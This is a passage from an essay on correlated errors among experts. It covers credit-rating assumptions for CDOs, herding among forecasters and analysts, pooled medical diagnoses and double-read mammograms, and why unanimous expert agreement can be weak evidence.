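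The danger was greater when a bank built a second CDO from the middle tranches of other CDOs. In the simulation, the middle tranche of this second CDO was AAA at a correlation of 0.2 but junk at 0.4. Many CDOs that banks sold before the crisis had this double structure, because they pooled tranches of mortgage securities, which were slices of pools of home loans.

### The rating agencies' assumptions

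Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, rated these securities using versions of the same statistical model. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people in the industry about how they chose the correlations. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reports that S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, such as subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), and that Moody's used a figure close to 0.3. S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs.

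Fitch seems to have assumed 0.55 for subprime mortgage securities, but a difference in how its model worked may have made this no stricter in practice. Fitch also rated only about 15% of CDOs by 2006–07. (All these figures apply to hidden variables that trigger defaults in the model, so the correlation they implied between the defaults themselves was lower.)

S&P and Moody's arrived at similar correlation figures in different ways. An interviewee told MacKenzie that S&P had partly reused its figure for companies in the same industry, which it had chosen to give results consistent with an older method. Moody's started from its own past rating changes and added some judgment. Mortgage securities had rarely defaulted, so neither agency had much data to work from. One study of losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 found a correlation of only 0.06, which made an assumption of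 0.3 look cautious.

All this evidence came from decades without a large nationwide fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investment firm's account of a March 2007 conference call in which Fitch said its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. Asked what would happen if they fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, Fitch said the models "would break down completely" and the damage might reach AAA tranches.

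The way the agencies divided the work made the error worse. One team rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for combining loans from many regions. A second team accepted those ratings and gave the CDO further credit for combining many securities. But the first round of pooling had already removed most of the risk of a local slump, and the second did little to reduce the risk of a national one. In about 2006, some specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages directly and got a correlation of around 0.8. They never wrote it up because they knew their method was simplistic and CDOs of this kind weren't their responsibility. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made the riskier kind of mortgage CDO unprofitable to create.

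More than 80% of the tranches studied in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) had ratings from two or three agencies. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report, also says that most CDOs had at least two ratings, but adds that the agencies' views "tended to be in sync". A second rating was still useful, because agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that only one of them had rated. Benmelech and Dlugosz think some banks had shopped around for the most generous agency. A second agency could guard against one unusually lenient rating, but it was much less useful against a mistaken assumption that both agencies made.

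In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of this kind, including 14% of those that had started at AAA. Later CDOs did much worse. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk by mid-2008. Downgraded tranches don't always default, and MacKenzie notes that most AAA tranches of ordinary subprime mortgage securities had survived. But the CDOs built from the lower tranches of those securities failed in large numbers.

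### Whether fees explain the ratings

A rival explanation is that the agencies knew their ratings were too high but wanted the business. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. In a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money", and that their combined revenues had doubled between 2002 and 2007. One analyst told a colleague in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

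Fees gave the agencies little reason to look for a higher correlation, but MacKenzie's comparison of two kinds of CDO suggests that many people believed the ratings. CDOs made from tranches of other corporate CDOs brought in fees, as mortgage CDOs did, but a single team rated them from top to bottom and examined the underlying companies' debts directly. This approach made the deals less attractive to banks, and the market for them stayed small. If fees had been the only influence, the agencies would have had the same reason to be lenient with these deals.

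The banks also kept many of the supposedly safest tranches. By late 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on mortgage CDOs and similar securities, and Merrill Lynch had written off $26.1 billion. The banks would presumably have sold the top tranches if they had known they were unsafe.

### Why it can pay to be wrong in company

Experts may also make the same mistake because they copy one another. Sometimes this is an honest inference, as when an investor sees others buying and concludes that they know something. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can also have a selfish reason to copy, because they want employers to think well of them. The argument, which Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises in a set of lecture slides, runs as follows:

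1. Some managers are able and others are not, and employers can't tell directly which are which.
2. Able managers see part of the same truth, so they tend to reach the same view. The others respond to noise, so their views are unrelated.
3. Investments partly depend on things nobody can predict, so able managers are sometimes all wrong together.
4. When an investment fails, an employer therefore blames a manager less if others made the same choice, since they may all have been able but unlucky.
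5. A manager who decides second may therefore copy the first, even when the second manager's own information points the other way.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers always agree with one another and are right 80% of the time, while the rest guess and are right half the time. An employer who assumes that two managers each followed their own judgment would estimate the chance that the second is able as follows.

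| Second manager's decision | Same as the first manager's | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

If the second manager's information contradicts the first one's choice, the two options are equally likely to be right. The second manager's reputation then averages about 56% after copying and 33% after dissenting. The employer loses a second opinion without knowing it, because the copied decision looks like independent agreement.

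If able managers' views were independent, the employer in this example would put the chance that the second manager is able at 62% after a right decision and 29% after a wrong one, whatever the first manager chose. Scharfstein and Stein therefore thought that their kind of herding required correlated views. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it requires them only in special cases. A manager who wants to look well informed needs to be right, and the first manager's choice is evidence about which option will turn out well.

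Evidence from stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, supports part of this theory. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts, even when they had been equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as the theory predicts.

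Analysts may stay close to the consensus because they have the same information or because they are hiding what they think. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) proposed a way to tell the difference in *Who Herds?* If analysts shade their forecasts towards the consensus, those who forecast above it should still turn out too low more often than too high. They found the reverse. Analysts who departed from the consensus tended to go too far, perhaps because a distinctive forecast attracts attention. This exaggeration makes individual forecasts worse, but it also makes analysts' errors less alike, so averaging can remove more of them.

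The two studies are compatible if analysts generally exaggerate but young analysts are more cautious than their seniors. Together they suggest that what employers and clients reward can push experts' errors closer together or further apart.

### The recessions that economists missed

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared economic growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted any year in which a country's economy shrank as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. The table shows how often the average private-sector growth forecast was negative.

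| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (out of 153) | False alarms (out of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, foreseeing six of the recessions by the April before. Its errors were very highly correlated with those of the private forecasters. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

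The count of five in 153 may understate how well economists anticipate recessions. A growth forecast is a best guess, and a sensible best guess falls below zero only when a recession is more likely than not. Recessions occurred in only 12% of the country-years. An economist who saw warning signs and raised their estimate of the chance of recession to 30% would usually still forecast some growth, and any recession that followed would count as a miss.

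The 153 recessions were also not all independent tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009, when one financial crisis hit most of the world. A single failure of foresight therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the total. An and colleagues used the average forecast for each country, so their figures can't show whether some individual economists gave a warning that the average concealed.

### Telling a surprise from a shared bias

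As with the coin forecasters, an unforeseeable outcome can make everyone wrong in the same direction. In the recession years, growth was on average 5.85 percentage points lower than economists had forecast the April before. An and colleagues chose those years for their bad outcomes, so the gap doesn't show that the economists were too optimistic.

A better test is whether forecasters' errors were predictable from what they already knew. Suppose a forecaster predicts 3% growth, then cuts the forecast to 2% after bad news. If the cut took full account of the news, the next revision is as likely to be up as down. If one cut is usually followed by another, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus, who proposed this test in 1987, thought that people accept good and bad news only gradually.

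An and colleagues applied the test to revisions from October to the following April, and from April to the next October. When private forecasters lowered their average forecast by one point in the first period, they lowered it by another 0.35 points, on average, in the second. The IMF lowered its forecast by another 0.21 points. Forecasters in many countries therefore shared an avoidable error, which a reader could have partly corrected by making each revision larger.

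Economists' average forecast can move too little even if no individual has made a mistake, because economists with different and unreliable information should each react cautiously to it.

In recession years, An and colleagues found that the pattern of repeated cuts almost disappeared and could not be distinguished from zero, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some slowness in revising forecasts. The clearest sign of a shared bias therefore comes from forecasts in general, and the missed recessions may owe more to surprise than to that bias.

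An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may miss recessions because they lack information, or because they fear that a wrong call would hurt them more than a right one would help. They also found that forecasters underestimated booms, by about 1.5 points even in December of the boom year. This is evidence against the idea that economists are merely reluctant to announce bad news, and An and colleagues take it as some support for the lack of information. But a fear of standing out from the crowd could explain both kinds of mistake.

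The mortgage ratings were less of a surprise. Griffin and Tang, who studied how agencies rated CDOs, mention the possibility that an economic catastrophe simply occurred, but cite evidence that this is improbable. The specialists who calculated a correlation of 0.8 showed that the agencies could have learned more from information they already had. Goldman Sachs began using a method broadly similar to the specialists' in about 2006 and seems to have got much gloomier results than the agencies. Late that year, it decided to sell or hedge its mortgage investments, though MacKenzie couldn't establish whether the new method was the reason.

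## What is gained by pooling the diagnoses of independent clinicians

Averaging the forecasts of four economic models reduced their error by only about 11%, because the models mostly erred in the same direction. Pooling diagnoses that doctors made separately has helped much more. The size of the gain is indirect evidence of how much doctors' errors differ, and the errors that remain after pooling a large group are a rough guide to those its members share.

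The gain also depends on whether the doctors who are wrong choose the same diagnosis. Suppose 40% of doctors would diagnose a case correctly, and a group of nine adopts its most common diagnosis, breaking ties at random. If all the other doctors would give the same wrong diagnosis, the group is right only 27% of the time, so the patient would do better with one doctor. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over six diagnoses, the group is right 74% of the time, because three votes out of nine are often enough to win. Pooling can therefore work well even on cases that most doctors get wrong.

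### Groups of up to ten diagnosticians

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. Each user works alone and submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers sampled ten users' answers to each case and combined some of them into virtual groups of two to nine. A user's first diagnosis earned one point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. The three diagnoses with the most points became the group's list, which counted as correct if it included a diagnosis the case's author had intended.

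| People pooled | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

Adding a second person produced more than half of the gain, but accuracy was still rising in groups of nine. Pairs of non-specialists were more accurate (77.7%) than single specialists working on cases in their own field (66.3%). Groups might do better partly because their lists are fuller, since some users may offer only one diagnosis. But when the researchers allowed one diagnosis per user and one per group, groups of nine were still 19.7 percentage points more accurate than individuals.

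The results for pairs imply that the correlation between users' errors was at most about 0.47. One person's list missed the correct diagnosis in 37.5% of cases, and a pair's pooled list missed it in 25%. A pooled list can't contain a diagnosis that neither member listed, so both members missed the correct one in at most 25% of cases. The second person therefore listed the correct diagnosis in at least a third of the cases that the first one missed, compared with the 62.5% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation was probably lower than 0.47, because a pooled list has only three places and sometimes leaves out a correct diagnosis that one member suggested.

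The users' errors weren't independent either. If they had been, and every case had been equally hard, at least three of nine users would have listed the correct diagnosis in 98% of cases. That would usually have put it in the group's top three, but groups of nine missed it in 14.4% of cases. Some of the correlation may come from hard cases rather than anything the users had learned, as with the separately written programs.

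Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, objected to how Barnett's team matched diagnoses. The team had merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not different names for the same wrong one. This split the votes for wrong answers and gave the correct answer an unfair advantage.

Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed the same cases with software that standardised the wording of each diagnosis and looked it up in SNOMED CT, a medical terminology that groups synonyms. The software could identify the correct diagnosis in 1,333 cases, each with answers from ten people. Under the same scoring rule, accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten. Pooling therefore still improved accuracy when diagnoses were matched more fairly, although the reanalysis didn't test this on new cases.

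The software may have exaggerated the gain in another way. It accepted only exact matches, so a user who wrote "sleep apnea" when the answer was "obstructive sleep apnea" was marked wrong. It also discarded the 13% of users' diagnoses that it couldn't identify. Pooling makes up for unlucky wording as well as for mistakes in medical judgment, which may be partly why the gain was larger than in Barnett's analysis.

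### When the most popular diagnosis is wrong

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) used data from two earlier experiments with British general practitioners (GPs). In the first, 260 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients on a computer. In the second, 30 GPs saw 12 patients played by actors. A program suggested possible diagnoses to some of the GPs in the first experiment, and to all of them for half their patients in the second. The researchers formed virtual groups of three to nine GPs and took the most common diagnosis in each group as the group's answer.

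Without the program, individual GPs were right 63% of the time about the computer patients and 48% of the time about the actors. Groups were more accurate on average in both experiments, but pooling reduced accuracy for one of the nine computer patients and, when GPs worked without the program, for five of the 12 actors. Pooling generally did worst on the hardest cases. When the correct diagnosis was the most popular one, pooling helped more if the GPs who were wrong had made different errors.

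These GPs had to ask for information and usually asked for only some of what was available. Every case included at least one finding that pointed strongly to the correct diagnosis, so GPs with the same questioning habits could all have missed the same clue.

Pooling helped more when GPs used the program, even though seeing the same suggestions could have made their mistakes more similar and pooling less useful. The number of actors for whom pooling reduced accuracy also fell from five to two. Blanchard and colleagues think the likely reason is that the program made individual GPs more accurate (57% instead of 48%), since a group does better when more of its members are right. Groups that adopted their most experienced member's diagnosis did worse than the average GP.

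*Unity Is Intelligence* (Ronzio, Campagner and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example of a shared gap in knowledge. Medical students, recent graduates and trainee doctors interpreted ten electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Between 75 and 140 people read each one, and the researchers formed virtual groups of up to 30. A group's most common answer was more accurate than an individual's on seven of the ECGs but generally less accurate on the other three.

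On two of those three ECGs, only about 10% of readers knew the answer, and the rest outvoted them. All the trainee cardiologists read one of these two ECGs correctly, but the accuracy of groups without them fell towards zero as the groups grew. Most participants had trained at the same institution, and Ronzio and colleagues suggest that many had never learned to recognise ECGs of this kind. The correct answer was still usually among a group's five most common answers, so a doctor who saw all five could have considered it.

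### Groups and their best members

Pooling is most useful when the doctors are about equally accurate. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right 88.9% of the time. Both majorities beat their group's average doctor by about 10 percentage points, but the second does worse than its best member. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), a study of breast and skin cancer diagnosis, found that groups did better than their best doctor when the members had similar accuracy, but not when they differed too much.

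Two similar doctors don't always make a good pair. Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996), in *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, formed 131 pairs from a national random sample of radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays). With a partner, the average radiologist's detection rate rose by 8–14% and the false-alarm rate by 4–10%. But some radiologists detected few additional cancers and had many more false alarms. A more experienced partner didn't always help a less experienced radiologist find more cancers.

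### Two readers for every mammogram

In English breast screening, two trained readers routinely examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 centres. Screening found 7,055 cancers, and only the second reader had noticed 627 of them (8.89%).

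It is possible to work out how good the readers would have to be to produce this figure if their errors were independent. Let s be a reader's sensitivity, the proportion of visible cancers that the reader catches, and assume it is the same for both. The first reader catches s of the cancers, and the second catches a further s(1 − s) that the first missed. The second reader's share of all the cancers found is therefore:

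s(1 − s) / (s + s(1 − s)) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

Suppose two readers each miss the same fraction m of visible cancers, and that their misses are independent. Of the cancers that at least one of them finds, a given reader will have missed a fraction m/(1 + m). Setting this equal to 0.0889 gives an m of about 9.8%, or a sensitivity of about 90%. Both readers would then miss 0.098 × 0.098, or about 1%, of visible cancers. That would be roughly 68 cancers in addition to the 7,055 that at least one reader found.

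But this calculation assumes independence and can't test it, because it uses only the cancers that somebody found. If there had been another 1,000 visible cancers that neither reader could recognise, the second reader would still have contributed 627 of the 7,055 found, but each reader's sensitivity would have been 79%, and together they would have missed 13% of visible cancers.

The additional cancers may also matter less to patients than those the first reader found. They were smaller and more often confined to the milk ducts (30.5% versus 22.0%), and some might never have caused harm.

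The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) avoids two complications of the English data, because the second radiologist never saw the first one's decision and there was no arbitration. It followed 99,013 screenings, and a woman was recalled if either radiologist was suspicious. The second radiologist added 82 of the 698 cancers that the two found. By the same formula, if the radiologists' errors were independent, each would have a sensitivity of about 87%, and together they would miss 1.8% of visible cancers, or about 13.

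### Cancers that neither reader found

Interval cancers are breast cancers that cause symptoms and are diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next screening. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 of them, not all of which were reading errors. According to a British government leaflet, *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments*, most interval cancers develop after the screening, some are present but don't show up on the mammogram, and readers may have missed a small number.

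Radiologists estimate how many interval cancers were missed by re-examining the earlier mammograms. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a Welsh review that classified 17.7% of 692 interval cancers as missed, and an Italian review that classified 22% of 130 as missed. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* reports 235 missed out of 1,012, or 23%, in Spain. At these rates, the Dutch radiologists would have missed 29 to 38 of the 162, two to three times the 13 expected from independent errors.

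However, the result depends heavily on what counts as a miss. *Reclassification of interval cancers and implications for disclosure of audit* applied two classifications to the same 470 interval cancers. The older one counted 54 (11%) as false negatives or as having suspicious features, while the newer one counted only 20 (4%) and moved the rest to a category for uncertain or minimal signs. At 4%, the Dutch radiologists would have missed only about seven, fewer than independence predicts. But none of these figures include missed cancers that were found only at the next screening.

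*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using records of 401,682 women in England whose second readers reported not seeing the first reader's decision. Of these women, 6,856 had a cancer found at that screening, at the next one, or in between. Both readers had recalled 3,251 of them, only the first reader 262, only the second 418, and neither 2,925.

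If the readers' decisions about these 6,856 women had been independent, both readers would have failed to recall about 1,554 of them, rather than 2,925. When the first reader didn't recall a woman, the second didn't either 87% of the time. The correlation between their decisions is 0.80, but it greatly overstates their shared mistakes, because many of the cancers found later didn't exist yet or didn't show on the mammogram. To measure the shared mistakes, we would need to know how many of the 2,925 cancers were visible, which the records don't show. If the readers' errors were independent, both would have missed about 34 visible cancers (262 × 418 / 3,251). The table shows what other numbers would imply.

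| Visible cancers that neither reader recalled | Chance that the second reader repeats the first one's miss | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8% | 0 |
| 150 | 26% | 0.22 |
| 500 | 54% | 0.50 |
| All 2,925 | 87% | 0.80 |

These women had 813 interval cancers. At the strict 4% rate, about 35 of them would have been visible, close to the number expected if readers' errors were independent. At the Welsh rate, about 145 would have been. Applying the Welsh rate to all 2,925 cancers gives about 520 visible ones. These estimates are rough, because one reader had recalled some of the women with interval cancers, and the reviews didn't cover cancers found at the next screening. They are consistent with an error correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

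### Copying and arbitration

Many of the second readers in England could see what the first had decided. *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* (Yee) reports that only 12 of the 33 centres in the 2018 study hid the first decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect of seeing that decision, using a larger set of records from the same trial. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader recommended a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. But when the first reader didn't recommend a recall, the second recommended one about 2.3% of the time in both conditions.

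Second readers therefore seem to have copied some alarms, but seeing the first decision didn't make them noticeably worse at catching cancers the first reader had missed. Cooper and colleagues' counts imply that only the second reader found 8.6% of cancers where the first decision was hidden and 9.3% where it was visible, so copying is unlikely to have distorted the 8.89% figure much. But centres chose their own procedures, and other differences between them could have hidden a small effect.

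The assumption that both readers are equally sensitive is less accurate. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that the readers disagreed about 57 of 670 cancers, and that the second reader was right about 69% of those. Cooper and colleagues suggest that more experienced people may read second more often. Their figures for hidden decisions imply that, if errors were independent, the first reader would miss about 9% of visible cancers and the second about 4%. Both would then miss 0.4% of them, so the original estimate of 1% is, if anything, too high for independent readers.

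Arbitration reduces unnecessary recalls. In the 2018 study, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have meant recalling 6.19% of women. Arbitration reduced this to 4.08%, lower than the first reader's rate of 4.76%.

But arbitration can also discard a correct second opinion. In Norway, *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) found that meetings to settle such cases dismissed 40,312 screenings that at least one radiologist had flagged, and that 117 of these were followed by interval cancers. The English figures suggest a larger loss. In Quinn and colleagues' data, at least one reader wanted to recall 3,931 of the women with cancer, but that round of screening found only 3,539 cancers. For the other 392 or so, either arbitration overruled the reader or further tests found nothing, though some of these women may have developed a new cancer later.

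### How much independence the evidence shows

The online cases probably make pooling look easier than it is in a clinic. They came with the relevant facts already selected, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. An expert panel vetted the cases, and users could flag unclear ones for removal, which may have excluded some of the rare or difficult cases on which doctors make the same mistakes. Nearly 80% of the users in Barnett's sample were students or trainees. The groups were also virtual, so nobody had to persuade a colleague or treat a patient based on the pooled answer.

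The evidence shows that clinicians with similar training do not all make the same mistakes. In the online cases, a second person caught at least a third of the first one's misses. Mammogram readers probably catch close to half, or more, of the visible cancers their colleagues miss. But if the true error correlation between mammogram readers is about 0.2, a second reader repeats about a quarter of the first one's misses, roughly three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent.

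These studies provide much less evidence about why clinicians share the remaining errors. A faint tumour may be hard for any reader to see, but the ECG that the trainee cardiologists all read correctly was hard mainly for people without their training.

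## What agreement among experts proves, and how shared errors come to light

When two mammogram readers both report a tumour, they may be right, or they may both have mistaken the same harmless shadow for one. How much their agreement proves depends on how likely they would both be to report a tumour if there were none.

Suppose forensic examiners compare marks from a crime scene with marks from a suspect. Their method has a 90% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each examiner is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If it is unsound, every examiner reports a match, whatever the truth.

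If the marks really match, an examiner reports a match with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. If they don't, the probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145. The report is 6.6 times as likely in the first situation as in the second, so it multiplies the odds of a true match by 6.6. If a match was as likely as not beforehand, it is now 87% likely. When n examiners all report a match, they multiply the odds by:

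(0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1)

Five unanimous reports multiply the odds by about 8, barely more than a single report does, and twenty unanimous reports multiply them by only about 4. If the method were certainly sound, five unanimous reports would multiply the odds by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million.

Five examiners with a sound method would almost never all report the same false match. If all five are wrong, the method is almost certainly to blame, and adding examiners doesn't make an unsound method less likely. Their agreement therefore can't multiply the odds of a true match by more than 10, which is one divided by the 10% chance that the method is unsound. The multiplier peaks at two examiners and then falls, because people make mistakes even with a sound method. Twenty examiners using a sound method would all recognise a true match only 36% of the time. If a match was as likely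 as not beforehand, a unanimous report of one from all twenty raises the chance that the method is unsound from 10% to 38%.

In this example, one dissenter makes the evidence much stronger. If four of five examiners report a match and one doesn't, they can't be using the unsound method, and the odds of a match rise by a factor of 19³, or 6,859.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that half of suspects are guilty, and used experimental estimates that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% with thirteen.

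Under a rule in the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges condemned. Gunn and colleagues modeled a panel of 23 judges and found that, if 1% of trials are biased, a unanimous vote to convict leaves a 59% probability of guilt, compared with 79% for a vote of 22 to 1. They took the judges' error rates from research on modern juries and caution that real judges would have talked to one another, so the exact figures mean little.

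### How far the assumptions matter

The table shows the factor by which unanimous reports multiply the odds of a true match under different assumptions about the examiners. In the last column, when the method is unsound, each examiner still independently rejects a tenth of the pairs that don't match.

| Examiners who all report a match | Method certainly sound | Original example | Only a 1% chance that the method is unsound | Unsound method still rejects a tenth of non-matches |
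|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.6 | 16 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 361 | 8.9 | 72 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.5 million | 8.0 | 78 | 13 |
| 20 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 36 | 35 |

The low ceiling is more robust than the decline. Even a 1% chance of a shared fault keeps the multiplier below 100. But if an unsound method can still partly tell matches from non-matches, more reports keep helping, though slowly.

The value of a dissenter is the result most sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose each examiner using an unsound method still has a 5% chance of reporting no match, whatever the truth. Unanimous reports then level off at a multiplier of 10, and a four-to-one split also gives 10 instead of 6,859. A court would therefore be unwise to treat a lone dissenter as proof that the method works.

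It also matters whether a faulty method gives random answers or the same answer every time, because repetition can rule out random error but not a consistent bias. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) compares models of both. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of working perfectly, and a broken one gives a positive result at random a quarter of the time. Two positive results from one instrument then multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 5, while one positive result from each of two such instruments multiplies them by only 4. The repeated result is stronger evidence because it suggests that the instrument isn't answering at random. But if a quarter of broken instruments always give a positive result and the rest always give a negative one, two positives from one instrument multiply the odds by only 2, while one from each of two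 instruments still multiplies them by 4.

### Large groups that remain fallible

A method that reported a match for everyone would soon arouse suspicion. More often, a profession's methods work on most cases and mislead nearly all of its members on the rest. Dietrich and Spiekermann built a jury theorem for this situation. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. The advisers don't talk to one another, but they may all rely on the same misleading bank accounts or the same theory.

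Their theorem replaces both of Condorcet's assumptions. Votes need to be independent only once common causes like these are held fixed. Voters must also face easy problems, on which each is more likely to be right than wrong, at least as often as correspondingly difficult ones. For example, problems on which voters are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as those on which they are right 30% of the time. Under these conditions, larger groups do better, but their accuracy approaches the proportion of problems that are easy (plus half the proportion on which voters do no better than a coin toss).

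Suppose 80% of problems are easy, and each adviser gets about 90% of those right but only about 10% of the hard ones. One adviser is then right 74% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and no panel, however large, will do better than 80%.

Without the condition on difficulty, larger groups can do worse. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, voters are right 99% of the time on half of all problems and 49% of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a majority of 10,001 is right only about 51% of the time, because it gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong. Adding voters can't make those problems easier, though better education or evidence might.

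The theorem describes how often a majority is right over many problems, so it doesn't contradict the finding that unanimous agreement among twenty examiners can be weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among five. If twenty examiners used a sound method on a true match, usually a large majority would agree and one or two would dissent.

### Why colleagues seldom find the error

A patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors usually can't tell why they agree. Shared training, shared evidence and copying can all produce the same pattern of agreement, as Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency*. They cite experiments in which people didn't recognise how little a second report adds when both reports rest on the same evidence, though people seemed to judge the effect of shared backgrounds better.

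Experts' confidence is not much help either. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This generally did better than the better individual, but it did worse on questions that most people got wrong, because confidence reflected how many others gave the same answer rather than whether it was correct.

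People who get the right answer may think they have made a mistake. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used an improved way of spreading the chromosomes apart and counted 46 in 261 of 265 embryonic lung cells. They then learned that another team had repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells but had suspended its study because it couldn't find all 48. Tjio and Levan thought that many published photographs also fitted 46 better.

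Formal quality checks can have the same weakness. In May 2016, the manufacturer Roche recalled a test that was reading 15–20% too high. The test was used in Australia to measure gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and the kidneys if there is too much in the blood. Koerbin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*, investigated why one laboratory hadn't noticed the error. An outside programme regularly sent laboratories samples to measure, but it compared each laboratory's results with those of others using the same method. Those laboratories had the same faulty reagents, so the inflated results looked normal, and a correct result would have looked about 15% too low.

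Roche's revised test then gave results about 20% too low, and laboratories using it again differed clearly from those using other methods. They probably blamed a "matrix effect", in which processed test samples behave differently from patients' blood. This was a plausible excuse because matrix effects do occur. Doctors who later reviewed patients' records reported no harm.

Forensic laboratories can also turn disagreement into agreement before anyone outside sees it. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, firearms examiners sometimes check a colleague's comparison without seeing the result. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 such checks. They then discussed the evidence until they agreed. A court that saw only the final conclusion would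 not know that the examiners had first disagreed.

### Measurements and trials

DNA testing exposed false hair matches because it didn't depend on how hairs look under a microscope. Medical laboratories can also check a routine test against a reference method, which is more accurate and less affected by other substances in the sample. But according to *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, reference methods exist for only about 110 of the substances that laboratories measure. For the others, laboratories can often compare their results only with one another's.

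Organisers can also send out untreated human serum, which makes it harder to blame a discrepancy on the sample. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* describes occasional use of this serum as a compromise, because checking that every processed sample behaves like patients' blood takes too much time and money.

A cheaper check uses results that a laboratory already has. Koerbin and colleagues calculated a moving average of 100 patients' results from the gentamicin records. It would have raised an alarm about two months before the first recall at one laboratory and six months before it at another. It missed the later 20% error at both, though a related method detected that error at one of them five days before the recall. Tracking averages can reveal a change, but not an error that has been there from the start.

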